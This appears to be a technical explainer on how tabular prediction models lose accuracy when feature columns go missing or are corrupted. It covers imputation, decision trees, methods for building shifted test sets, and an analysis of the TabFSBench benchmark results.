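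$$f^\star = \beta_0 + \beta_{obs}^\top X_{obs} + \beta_{mis}^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[X_{mis} \mid X_{obs}, M\right]$$

The vector $M$ records which values are missing. This pattern can itself be informative, as in the earlier example of doctors who choose whom to test.

When features are related nonlinearly, losing one can make a linear model inadequate. In an example from *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020), the target is the sum of two features plus noise, and the second feature grows exponentially with the first. If only $X_1$ is available, the best prediction is $X_1 + \exp(X_1)$. A linear model refitted on $X_1$ cannot reproduce this curve, so the old model would beat it if the missing $X_2$ were filled in with $\exp(X_1)$. Refitting therefore isolates the effect of the lost information only when the new model is flexible enough to capture how the target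 depends on the remaining features.

With a nonlinear model, even a perfect estimate of the missing feature's expected value may give the wrong prediction. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) uses the target $Y = X_1 + X_2^2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If $X_2$ is missing and its overall mean, 0.5, is filled in, the model predicts $X_1 + 0.25$ and its MSE rises by about 0.096. Filling in the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1$ produces the correct prediction, $X_1 + X_1^2$, because $X_1$ determines $X_2$. But if $X_2$ varied randomly around that expected value, the average of $X_2^2$ given $X_1$ would exceed the square of the expected value by the variance of $X_2$ given $X_1$, and the predictions would be too low by that amount on average.

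The error can be much larger for other functions. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) considers the target $X_2^3 - 3X_2$, where $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus a random deviation with mean 0. If $X_1 = 1$ and the deviation is $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ with equal probability, $X_2$ is about 2.41 or $-0.41$. The target is then about 6.83 or 1.17, which averages 4, but inserting the expected value of $X_2$, which is 1, into the function gives $-2$.

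In this example, the filled value of $X_2$ can give the right predictions everywhere only if it jumps at some point as $X_1$ increases. The best prediction rises steadily with $X_1$, but the function $X_2^3 - 3X_2$ falls as $X_2$ goes from $-1$ to 1. For the model's output to run from very low to very high, the filled value has to get from below $-1$ to above 1. If it changed continuously, it would pass through this interval, and the predictions would fall where they should rise. A model refitted on $X_1$ avoids this problem because it learns the average outcome for each $X_1$ directly.

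### Features that are present but wrong

The loss has the same two parts when a column is still there but its values have changed. The next table uses the model with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, a noise variance of 1 and $r = 0.8$. The last column gives the error of a linear model refitted on labelled rows that contain the changed feature.

| What happens to $x_1$ | MSE, old model | MSE, refitted model |
|---|---|---|
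| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missing, filled with its mean | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Unrelated values from the same distribution | 3.00 | 1.36 |
| Random measurement error with variance 1 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Every value one standard deviation too high | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value a tenth of what it was | 1.81 | 1.00 |

A hijacked sensor that replays old readings, the case that worried Kulinski and colleagues, delivers values from the same distribution that are unrelated to the current ones. The old model's error is then $x_1 - x_1' + \varepsilon$, where $x_1'$ is the replayed value. The difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one, so the MSE rises by 2 rather than by 1. The replayed column contains no more information than an empty one, but it raises the MSE twice as much because the model responds to every false reading.

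Refitting the model can remove all of the loss caused by an offset or a change of scale, because it can adjust the constant or the weight of $x_1$. But random measurement error destroys part of the information in $x_1$. A refitted model reduces the weight of $x_1$ and relies more on $x_2$, which lowers the MSE to 1.26 but not to 1.00.

### One filled value in a decision tree

In a linear model, a small change in the value filled in for a missing feature changes the prediction slightly. A decision tree compares that value with a threshold, so a small change can have a large effect or none. The table shows a tree that first splits on oldpeak, the depth of the ST segment, at 1 mm and then splits both groups by age. The numbers are invented.

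| Oldpeak | Age | Patients | Ill | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 mm | Under 55 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Up to 1 mm | 55 or over | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Above 1 mm | Under 55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Above 1 mm | 55 or over | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the tree predicts illness for everyone above 1 mm and is correct for 75 of the 100 patients. Suppose the clinic stops doing exercise tests and the software fills in 0.89 mm, the mean in the pooled heart data. Every patient then takes the "up to 1 mm" branch, where the predicted risk is 0.10 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones. Both are below the threshold, so the tree predicts illness for nobody and is correct for 55 patients, no better than a constant prediction.

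A tree refitted on age alone would predict a risk of 0.30 for the younger patients, since 15 of the 50 are ill, and 0.60 for the older ones, since 30 of the 50 are ill. It would be right about 65 of the 100 patients, so 10 of the 20 points of accuracy that the old tree lost were avoidable.

How much of the loss is avoidable, and how much is due to lost information, depends on the score. The old tree with the filled value and the refitted tree both rank the older patients above the younger ones, so both have a ROC-AUC of 0.65, down from 0.82 with complete data. By ROC-AUC, then, the whole loss is due to lost information. Accuracy also shows an avoidable loss, but only because the old tree's predicted risks are all below the 0.5 threshold.

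If the mean had been 1.05 mm instead of 0.89 mm, every patient would have taken the other branch. The tree would then have classified them all as ill and been correct for only 45.

The tree also loses any later splits in the unused branch, including those on other features. Suppose the tree split on cholesterol only among patients above 1 mm. Once every patient goes down the other branch, cholesterol no longer affects any prediction, although the clinic still measures it.

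The tree cannot distinguish a filled 0.89 from a measured one. Training on filled rows does not always solve this. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) proves that, even with unlimited data, a model trained on filled rows gives the best possible prediction for such a row only if it can detect that the value was missing.

Gradient-boosted trees also send all rows down the same branch at every split on a missing feature. This might explain why they can lose accuracy steeply when features are missing. Another possible explanation is that boosting may rely heavily on a few strong features, because each split uses whichever feature helps most at that point, and a similar feature then has little left to add.

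Both explanations are hypotheses, since we can't tell from a steep fall in the score which splits caused it. One could test the branch explanation by sending every row down both sides of each affected split and averaging the predictions, weighted by each side's share of training rows. In the example tree, this gives risks of 0.30 and 0.60, the same as refitting, and restores accuracy to 65%. If boosted trees recovered much less accuracy this way than by refitting, sending rows down a single branch could not be the main cause of the fall.

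### When either feature is useless alone

Some features are informative only in combination. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end, for example, is on when the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half of the time, independently of the other, a model given both positions can predict the lamp's state perfectly. Given only one position, it is right half of the time, which is no better than guessing.

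A tree for this problem splits on the first switch and then, in both branches, on the second. If the software records the first switch as "down" for every row, the tree predicts "on" whenever the second switch is up and is right half of the time. Refitting the tree does not help, because the position of one switch alone gives no information about the lamp. All of the lost accuracy is due to missing information, even though the second switch is still recorded as accurately as before.

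Real features usually have some effect of their own as well. This can be written as a linear model with a product term:

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_1x_2 + \varepsilon$$

If the features are standardised and independent, replacing $x_1$ with 0 raises the MSE by $b_1^2 + b_3^2$, because the product term also becomes 0. If $b_1 = 0$, $x_1$ has no correlation with the target, but losing it still raises the MSE by $b_3^2$.

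### Redundant columns and how a model weights them

Redundancy between columns limits how much information is lost when one goes missing, but whether the old model benefits depends on the weights it learned. Suppose two columns are exact copies of each other and the target equals their common value $x$ plus noise. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions on complete data. If the first column goes missing, a model with weights of 1 and 0 loses all information about $x$ and its MSE rises by 1, while a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predicts $0.5x$ and its MSE rises by only 0.25. With ten copies and weights of 0.1 each, losing one column would raise the MSE by 0.01.

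The model with unequal weights would lose nothing if the second column failed instead. If each column is equally likely to fail, its average loss is 0.5, still twice that of the model with equal weights. The two models score the same on a clean test set, because their predictions differ only when a column is missing or wrong.

The training method determines which of these weights a model learns. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses minimum-norm linear regression, which selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data equally well. For two exact copies of a feature, it would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, rather than 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1.

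The paper studies spurious features, such as an image's background, that correlate with the target in the training data but do not define it. In one example, a model without one of two correlated spurious features gives the other a weight of 1 instead of 2/3, so an error in that feature affects the prediction 1.5 times as much.

Refitting on fewer columns can therefore make a model more sensitive to changes in the columns that are left, even though it predicts better when those columns are unchanged. In the example with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, refitting raises the weight of $x_2$ from 1 to 1.8. If every value of $x_2$ later came out one standard deviation too high, the refitted model's MSE would rise by 3.24, compared with 1 for the original model.

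Older research on classifiers looked for training methods that deliberately spread weight across features. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) trains a classifier to do well on average over random corruptions of its inputs, including one that sets features to zero. According to the paper, this encourages a non-zero weight on every feature, in case that feature is among those that survive. It considers the resulting redundancy a key reason the method works well when features disappear at test time, for instance because a sensor breaks.

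*Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) applies the principle that no single feature should get too much weight, however informative it seems during training. The paper tested this by deleting a random share of the pixels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. A support vector machine, here a linear classifier, made fewer errors than the competing methods when it had been trained with features left out at random. Its advantage was clearest when more than half of the pixels were missing. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so these results may not hold for a table in which every column measures something different.

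### What happened when columns were removed from real tables

Cheng and colleagues used TabFSBench to measure how much accuracy fell on real tables. In one set of tests, they removed a single column at a time. In two others, they removed more and more columns, starting with those most strongly or most weakly correlated with the target. In a fourth, they removed columns at random. They left the models unchanged and imputed the missing values.

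For comparison, they also trained models on only the remaining columns, like the model refitted on $x_2$ above, and treated their scores as an upper bound. The difference between the score of such a retrained model and that of a model trained on all columns estimates the loss in accuracy due to the missing information. The difference between the retrained model's score and that of the old model with imputed values estimates the avoidable loss.

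The bound is not a strict limit, because a retrained model makes errors of its own. Another algorithm might do better with the same columns, and a small training set can keep any model from predicting as well as possible. If the old and retrained models do equally well, the missing column may have had no substitute, as with the lamp switches, or the retrained model may have failed to find one.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the importance of the removed columns by adding up their correlations with the target. This sum had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss in performance. Removing columns more strongly related to the target generally did more harm, and the relationship was roughly linear.

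A correlation of 0.74 means that a straight line accounts for about 55% of the variation in the losses, since $0.74^2 \approx 0.55$. Some of that 55% may reflect the number of columns removed, because removing more columns tends to increase both the sum and the loss. The remaining 45% or so depends on things that the sum leaves out.

### What a sum of correlations misses

The sum doesn't account for overlap between columns. In the example with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, each feature has a correlation of 0.84 with the target, so removing both features instead of one doubles the sum. The old model's MSE, however, rises by 1.00 when one feature is missing and by 3.60 when both are. A refitted model's MSE rises by only 0.36 when one is missing, because the remaining column can replace much of the missing one. When both are missing, it rises by 3.60, ten times as much.

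Correlations also describe the data, not how much a model relies on each feature. Suppose that $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, again with a noise variance of 1 and $r = 0.8$. The feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.57 with the target, but only because it is correlated with $x_1$. A regression with enough training data gives $x_2$ a weight close to 0, so removing it barely lowers accuracy. Another model might divide the weight between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and removing $x_2$ would then lower its accuracy more.

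Conversely, a column can matter without being correlated with the target. Each lamp switch has a correlation of 0 with the lamp. Room temperature in the sensor example is also uncorrelated with the target, and the model uses it only to correct the reading. If the temperature went missing, the old model's MSE would rise by 0.64, since its weight is $-0.8$. A procedure that removes the most weakly correlated columns first would start with such a column, although the model depends on it.

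A curved relationship can produce the same result. If both very low and very high values of a feature indicate high risk, its correlation with risk can be near 0, but a tree with two splits can still use the feature well.

### Why losing a weak feature sometimes helps

Removing a weakly correlated column slightly improved the score in some of Cheng and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is overfitting, in which a model learns a relationship that exists only by chance in the training data.

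Suppose a standardised feature is independent of the others, its true weight is $b$, and the model's estimate of that weight is $\hat b$. When the feature is present, the error in the weight adds $(b - \hat b)^2$ to the MSE. When the feature is missing and replaced by its mean, the MSE rises by $b^2$ instead. Losing the feature therefore lowers the MSE whenever $\hat b$ has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as $b$ in magnitude.

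With 100 training rows and a noise variance of 1, the estimated weight typically differs from the true weight by about 0.1. If the true weight is 0.05, losing the feature has about a 62% chance of lowering the expected error. If the true weight is 0.3, the chance is about 0.3%. A larger training set makes the estimate more precise, so gains from losing a feature should become rarer and smaller.

A column can also make predictions worse once another is missing. In the sensor example, the old model has an MSE of 2.00 when only the reading is missing. If the temperature is missing too, the model predicts the mean for every row and the MSE falls to 1.36. Removing more columns therefore does not always increase the error.

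Chance in the test set can have a similar effect. In a test set of 276 patients, like the one Wang and colleagues used for heart disease, one more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.36 percentage points. A small gain after removing a column may come from a few patients whose predictions happened to become correct, and it may not recur with other patients.

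## How is a shifted test set built?

To measure how much a feature shift lowers accuracy, researchers train a model once, freeze it and score it on held-out rows, called the clean test set. They then build the shifted test set by altering some features of those rows while leaving the targets unchanged, and score the same model again. Only the altered features differ between the two tests, so any difference between the scores must come from them.

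### The same rows, scored twice

Freezing the model includes freezing how the software prepares the data. The means, standard deviations and imputed values must all come from the training rows. If the software standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, recalculating these two numbers from the shifted test set would undo a change of unit, and the test would show no drop in accuracy. For a tabular foundation model, the labelled context rows must also stay complete. If the tester deletes a column from both the context and the new rows, the network predicts from a smaller but consistent table, much as a retrained model would.

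Using the same rows also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a model classifies 242 of 276 patients correctly, and after a change to one column it gets 10 of those 242 wrong but 3 of the other patients right. Its accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points, from 87.7% to 85.1%. If the two scores came from separate groups of 276 patients, the standard error of the difference (how much it varies by chance) would be about 2.9 points, more than the fall itself. With the same patients it is about 1.3 points, because only the 13 patients whose predictions changed between right and wrong contribute to the difference.

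Comparing a model's scores on two populations shows how it performs after a real move, but cannot isolate the effect of one feature as altering a single column does. Between Cleveland and Switzerland, for example, the share of ill patients, the kinds of patients and possibly the equipment all differ. The baseline for a constant answer is much higher in Switzerland, so a model could score higher there even if it had become worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which compares scores between populations, found that the gap in scores was strongly related to the change in the label distribution.

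Some artificial shifts change the population too. *AdapTable* (2024), which presents a method for adapting models to unlabelled test data, uses six artificial corruptions. Four alter values in the test rows. The other two resample the test rows, favouring those with unusual values in the most important numerical or categorical column. This changes which cases are in the test set and may change the share of each class.

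### TabFSBench step by step

TabFSBench applies the paired design to missing columns. Cheng and colleagues chose twelve public tables, four for each of three tasks.

| Task | Table | Rows | Numerical columns | Categorical columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | credit | 1,000 | 7 | 13 |
| | electricity | 45,312 | 8 | 0 |
| | heart | 918 | 6 | 5 |
| | MiniBooNE | 72,998 | 50 | 0 |
| Three or four classes | Iris | 150 | 4 | 0 |
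| | penguins | 345 | 4 | 2 |
| | eye_movements | 10,936 | 27 | 0 |
| | jannis | 83,733 | 54 | 0 |
| Regression | abalone | 4,178 | 7 | 1 |
| | bike | 10,886 | 6 | 3 |
| | concrete | 1,031 | 8 | 0 |
| | laptop | 1,275 | 8 | 14 |

For each table, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on all columns and score it on complete test rows.
2. Rank the columns by their Pearson correlation with the target, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line.
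3. Remove columns from the test rows.
4. Fill the gaps by mean or mode imputation.
5. Score the same model again.

The third step differs between the four sets of tests described earlier. Two of them follow the ranking. For the heart data, removing one column at a time gives 11 shifted test sets. Random removal uses up to 10,000 different combinations of columns at each severity level.

The heart data never reach this limit, because there are at most 462 ways to remove a given number of their 11 columns. The credit data have 20 columns, and there are 184,756 ways to remove ten of them, so 10,000 sets cover about 5%. An average over thousands of sets depends little on which sets the program drew, but it still depends on the test rows, because every set uses the same rows and a small table such as Iris has few of them.

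The severity levels also mean different things in different tables. Losing one column removes 25% of the features in Iris but less than 2% in jannis.

Pearson's correlation is only one way to rank columns by importance, and other measures give somewhat different orders. Cheng and colleagues report values of Kendall's tau between 0.49 and 0.61 for the agreement between rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of column pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, these values mean that two rankings agree on roughly 75% to 80% of the pairs. For the heart data, they would disagree on 11 to 14 of 55 pairs. The column that the benchmark removes first may therefore not be the most important one by another measure.

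The ranking is least reliable for targets with three or more classes. Computing a correlation requires numbering the classes, and the result depends on their order. Suppose three classes are equally common and a feature is 1 for one of them and 0 for the others. Its correlation with the target is 0 if that class has the middle number, but 0.87 if it has the highest.

### Ways to simulate a lost or damaged column

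The replacement values can affect the score as much as the choice of column. The next table shows how different changes to $x_1$ affect its spread, its correlation with $x_2$ and the error of the unchanged model. It uses the linear model from the previous section, with a noise variance of 1 and two standardised features that each have a weight of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

| What replaces $x_1$ | Standard deviation | Correlation with $x_2$ | MSE |
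|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean data) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Its mean | 0.00 | undefined | 2.00 |
| A constant 6.5 standard deviations below the mean | 0.00 | undefined | 44.25 |
| A random training value, or its own values permuted | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Its expected value given $x_2$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| That expected value plus another row's deviation from it | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.72 |
| Its own value plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
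| Its own value, twice as far from the mean | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Its own value with the sign reversed | 1.00 | −0.80 | 5.00 |

Filling in zeros can do little harm or cause large errors, depending on the column's scale. In a standardised column, zero is the mean. In a blood pressure column with a mean of 130 mmHg and a standard deviation of 20, zero is 6.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a linear model multiplies that error by the feature's weight. A decision tree is less sensitive to such extremes, because all values below its lowest threshold for a feature have the same effect.

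Replacing a value with a random one from the same column of the training data roughly preserves the column's distribution but removes its relationship with the other columns. *AdapTable* fills missing values this way. Permutation shuffles the column's test values among the rows, which preserves the distribution exactly. Both methods simulate a sensor that replays old readings more closely than one that has stopped.

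In the table, random values do more harm than the mean, but on real data the difference can be smaller. *Tabular Incremental Inference* (2026) compared mean and random imputation on one dataset. Mean imputation scored 0.700 and random imputation 0.702 with half of the values missing, 0.685 and 0.662 with 75% missing, and 0.650 and 0.648 with 90% missing. The scores differ by more than 0.002 only with 75% missing, and one dataset is not enough to show which rule is generally better.

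Permuted columns are also hard to detect. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) applied ten kinds of manipulation to 5%, 10% or 25% of a dataset's columns and tested whether different methods could find the altered ones. Methods that examine each column separately failed completely when the columns were permuted. One manipulation applied the same permutation to every selected column, which preserves the relationships among those columns and breaks only their relationships with the rest. This would happen if a device replayed yesterday's readings from all its sensors.

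Added noise leaves a column partly informative, and its effect depends on its size. In AdapTable's tests, the normally distributed noise has a standard deviation one tenth of the column's own. The uniform noise ranges from minus to plus a tenth of the column's standard deviation, so its variance is a third as large as that of the normal noise. For the linear model, even the normal noise would raise the error by only 1% per column. A model that does well on such a test may still fail when a sensor is badly damaged. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which covers the detection of unusual rows in tables, instead applies its corruptions at several severity levels. The corruptions include noise, missing values, rescaled numbers, and categories replaced by "unknown" or by a random category.

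Rescaling can shift a column's mean a long way, though it doesn't weaken the correlation between columns. If a device starts to read 10% too high, the mean of the blood pressure column above rises from 130 to 143, or 0.65 standard deviations. With a weight of 1 on the standardised column, the model's MSE rises from 1.00 to 1.43, almost entirely because of the higher mean. The same 10% error in a column with a mean of 0 would raise the MSE only to 1.01.

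A tester can also leave the missing values blank and rely on the model's own way of handling them. Cheng and colleagues compared this with imputation for Llama3-8B, a general language model. When 30% to 80% of the columns were missing, the model scored higher with its own handling than with the mean filled in. The scores appear to come only from the heart data, the one table in the benchmark with 11 columns, so the result may not hold for other tables.

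A test can let each model handle missing columns itself, which measures how the model performs without imputation, or it can fill the columns in the same way for every model, which compares how the models use identical inputs. Either approach is valid, but if one model receives filled columns and another handles the missing ones itself, the difference between their scores also reflects how the missing columns were handled.

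### Rows that could not exist

Replacing one column can create impossible combinations of values. If a table's work-experience column goes missing and the software fills in a mean of 15 years, a 19-year-old will appear to have started work at four. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The training data contain no such rows, so the model has to extrapolate.

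Most of this criticism concerns permutation importance, which estimates how important a feature is by permuting its column and measuring the rise in error. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that a model with columns for sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men after permutation. They argue that the rise in error can then depend much more on how the model extrapolates than on how it treats real cases.

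One test used simulated data with ten features and 2,000 rows, where the target was a known linear function. Five features had the same weight, and the correlation between two of them was varied. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the five as equally important. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

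Another simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The target depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so in nearly all the training rows both values were low or both were high. Permuting $x_2$ produced many rows with one low and one high value. For these rows, some trees predicted the average target of the low-value training rows and others predicted that of the high-value rows, so the forest's predictions changed even though $x_2$ had no effect on the target.

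A robustness test can include rows with strange combinations of feature values if the model may meet such rows in use. If a clinic's software replaces missing values with the mean, strange combinations will occur there too, and the model's mistakes on them are part of the loss in accuracy. The same is true of a sensor that replays old readings. But the corruption in the test must match what would happen in use. For example, permuting a column is a poor substitute for missing values that the clinic's software would fill with a sensible estimate.

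Another reply is to keep the new rows close to the real ones. One method predicts the column from the other columns, permutes the prediction errors among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. For the linear model, this gives the MSE of 1.72 in the table. Some of the new values may still be impossible, so Borgonovo and colleagues build on this method by first converting each column to a normal distribution and converting the results back afterwards. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal. A yes-or-no column such as pregnancy does not fit this assumption well.

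Such rows are more plausible, but they represent a milder failure because they keep the part of the column that the other columns can predict, which a dead sensor would not provide. The MSE of 1.72 is therefore too low an estimate for a device that replays old data, where the MSE is 3.00.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing the feature and training a new model. This avoids impossible rows but measures only the lost information. *TRIP* (2025) keeps permutation and tests whether it causes extrapolation. It adds a column of random numbers before training and measures how far permuted rows lie from the training rows that share their leaves in the model's trees. If permuting a real column moves rows farther from those training rows than permuting the random column does, the real column's importance score may be unreliable. The same check could show when a shifted test set depends heavily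 on extrapolation.

### Random columns or a whole device

Whoever builds the test set also has to choose which values to remove. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the three standard mechanisms. Values are missing completely at random if the program removes each one independently with a fixed probability. They are missing at random if that probability depends on other recorded columns, for example because doctors order more ECGs for older patients. They are missing not at random if it depends on the lost value itself, as when a device cannot record very high readings.

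Removing scattered values also differs from removing columns. AdapTable removes each value, or each column, with a probability of 20%, so in a table with 11 columns a row loses 2.2 values on average either way. Removing single values takes the most important feature from about a fifth of the rows, whereas removing columns takes it from all rows or none, and there is a 9% chance that no column is removed. A score from a single draw of columns is therefore weak evidence about the model, which is a good reason to test many sets of columns, as TabFSBench does.

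A device often supplies several columns, so the accuracy lost when it fails can differ even from the average loss over many randomly removed sets. Suppose two of the 11 columns come from the same machine. A program that removes four columns at random removes both in 11% of draws and only one in 51%. In those 51%, the remaining column may still carry much of the lost information, but when the machine breaks, both are gone. Random removal can therefore understate the loss from a failed device if its columns carry overlapping information that matters to the prediction, or overstate it if they matter little.

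Cheng and colleagues include a more realistic test with the heart data, which removes columns in stages according to the examination they come from. The first stage removes the two ECG columns, resting ECG result and ST slope, and the next removes the exercise-test results. Removing two columns at random would select the two ECG columns only once in 55 draws on average.

The stages still don't quite match what a clinic would lose. A clinic without an ECG machine would lack oldpeak from the start, and one without an exercise test would probably lack the maximum heart rate, which Cheng and colleagues count among the basic features. Anyone designing such a test needs to know how the data in each column were obtained, which the column names alone may not show.

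*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) uses a graph to model how columns and noise affect which values go missing or change. The user specifies a general pattern of corruption, and a program searches within it for the settings that harm the model most. The result is a bad case rather than a typical one, and it is only as realistic as the pattern the user specified.

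Removing columns at random requires no medical knowledge and works the same way for every table, so it suits comparisons of many models. A clinic that wants to know whether its model can run without an ECG machine would learn more from a single test that removes the columns the machine supplies.

### Why added columns are rarely tested

A conventional frozen model does not use an added column, so it scores the same with or without the column, and the test cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

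A test of added columns is informative when the model can use them, which requires some indication of what each new column means, such as labelled rows, a column name or the column's relation to the old features. One could build the test by hiding several columns during training and restoring them in the test rows. The score without the restored columns would be the baseline, and the score of a model trained on all columns would show roughly how much the restored columns could improve it.

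*Tabular Incremental Inference* is one of the few works that study this case. Its method, TabII, uses placeholders for columns that may arrive later. Doubling the placeholders' length lowered TabII's scores slightly on three datasets, from 0.749 to 0.737, from 0.854 to 0.835 and from 0.752 to 0.745. With only unlabelled test data at prediction time, TabII reached 95.8% of its fully supervised performance. This figure compares TabII with itself, so it does not show how much of the performance came from the new columns.

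## Which models lose least when columns are missing?

Cheng and colleagues tested 24 models on TabFSBench: three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, 18 neural networks, the general language model Llama3-8B, and two tabular LLMs, TabLLM and UniPredict. Some of the models that lost the smallest share of their accuracy were among the least accurate to begin with, so a small loss is not enough reason to choose a model. UniPredict, TabLLM and CatBoost were the most accurate on average when columns were missing, but some of the figures for the two tabular LLMs contradict each other.

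### Losses and ranks

The table gives the relative gap, the change in score divided by the clean score, after randomly removing 20%, 40% and 80% of the columns. For classification, this is the percentage of accuracy lost, and for regression, the percentage by which RMSE rose. NODE is a neural network made of layers of small decision trees. ModernNCA predicts from the labelled training rows closest to the new row, using a learned distance measure. TabPFN here is the first version, from 2023.

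| Model | Two classes: 20 / 40 / 80% removed | Three or four classes: 20 / 40 / 80% removed | Regression: 20 / 40 / 80% removed | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPredict | 1.9 / 3.8 / 7.4 | 13.5 / 13.7 / 13.9 | cannot do it | 2.9 |
| TabLLM | 2.2 / 4.2 / 6.6 | 0.7 / 1.7 / 31.4 | cannot do it | 3.3 |
| CatBoost | 3.5 / 10.5 / 23.8 | 4.3 / 12.3 / 37.4 | 25 / 64 / 135 | 4.8 |
| MLP | 2.4 / 6.2 / 18.5 | 2.3 / 6.5 / 20.3 | 3 / 8 / 18 | 8.8 |
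| TabPFN | 4.8 / 11.8 / 23.5 | 2.0 / 6.9 / 22.8 | cannot do it | 10.4 |
| ModernNCA | 16.1 / 27.1 / 32.9 | 8.7 / 20.6 / 46.2 | 16 / 37 / 80 | 12.1 |
| LightGBM | 6.5 / 19.2 / 31.0 | 4.7 / 14.4 / 39.8 | 24 / 60 / 116 | 13.1 |
| XGBoost | 7.6 / 21.8 / 32.8 | 4.3 / 12.5 / 34.2 | 23 / 59 / 120 | 13.6 |
| NODE | 0.9 / 3.1 / 10.9 | 0.2 / 2.3 / 8.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 16.6 |

The average rank is based on the scores themselves, and 1 is best. It covers each task at six severities, from the complete table to 100% removal. The tabular LLMs are averaged over only the 12 classification rankings. CatBoost's 4.8 also includes six regression rankings, where it did very well. On the 12 classification rankings alone, CatBoost averages 6.2, so the tabular LLMs' lead on shared tasks is larger than it appears in the last column.

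On two-class tables with 40% of the columns missing, the boosted-tree models XGBoost and LightGBM lost about a fifth of their accuracy. CatBoost, also a boosted-tree model, lost about a tenth, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) lost 6%. But on tables with more than two classes, CatBoost lost about as much as XGBoost.

### A model that has learned little has little to lose

NODE has some of the smallest gaps but one of the worst ranks. TabTransformer is similar. Its RMSE rose by only 0.3% with 80% of the columns removed, but its average rank was 18.9, the worst of all.

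When all the columns are removed in the regression tests, every row looks the same and a model can only predict a constant. NODE's RMSE was then 0.9% higher than on complete data, so having the columns had lowered its error by only about 1%. CatBoost's RMSE rose by 167%, which means the columns had lowered its error by more than 60%.

To see how this affects the ranking, suppose that every model has an RMSE of 100 once all columns are gone. The published gaps then imply these errors:

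| Model | Complete table | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 37 | 47 | 62 | 72 | 88 |
| ModernNCA | 50 | 58 | 68 | 78 | 90 |
| MLP | 80 | 82 | 86 | 90 | 95 |
| NODE | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

CatBoost's error nearly doubles when 60% of the columns are missing, but it is still the lowest. These numbers are only illustrative because the real averages come from four different tables, but they are consistent with the published ranks at 60% removal, where CatBoost was first of 20 models, ModernNCA second, the MLP tenth and NODE seventeenth.

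Classification has the same problem. On the credit data, five neural networks scored exactly 0.695 both on the complete table and after the removal of any single column. They would get this score if they predicted that every borrower was a good risk and 69.5% of the test borrowers were good risks. One of the five is Saint, a transformer that ranked between first and third on two-class tables with 20% to 80% of the columns removed. Part of its apparent robustness comes from a table whose columns it seems to have ignored.

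TabTransformer scored 0.522 on what appear to be the complete heart data. Since 55.3% of patients in the pool were ill, predicting illness for everyone would have scored about 0.55, so something probably went wrong in training. The batch size, the number of rows a network processes before it adjusts its parameters, may be the cause. Cheng and colleagues fixed it at 1,024, but the heart data contain only 918 patients. Each pass through that table would then produce only one adjustment, and some of the networks may have had too few. If so, better training would raise their clean scores and probably their gaps as well.

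### Does clean accuracy predict accuracy after removal?

Cheng and colleagues plotted each model's performance on complete tables against its average performance over all severities, and concluded that models that do well on complete tables also tend to do well when columns are missing. As a closer test, the next table uses their published ranks to give the rank correlation between the models' ranking on complete tables and their ranking after columns are removed. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

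| Task | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (24 models) | 0.60 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Three or four classes (24 models) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Regression (20 models) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The claim holds for regression, and for tables with three or four classes when up to about 40% of the columns are missing. For two-class tables, it holds only loosely when 20% are missing and fails when more are missing. Averaging over all tasks and shares of missing columns hides these differences.

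The models that break the rule are mostly those with the best clean scores:

| Model | Two classes: rank at 0 / 20 / 40 / 60 / 80% | Three or four classes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 / 22 / 24 / 24 / 23 | 1 / 1 / 4 / 16 / 22 | 4 / 5 / 2 / 2 / 6 |
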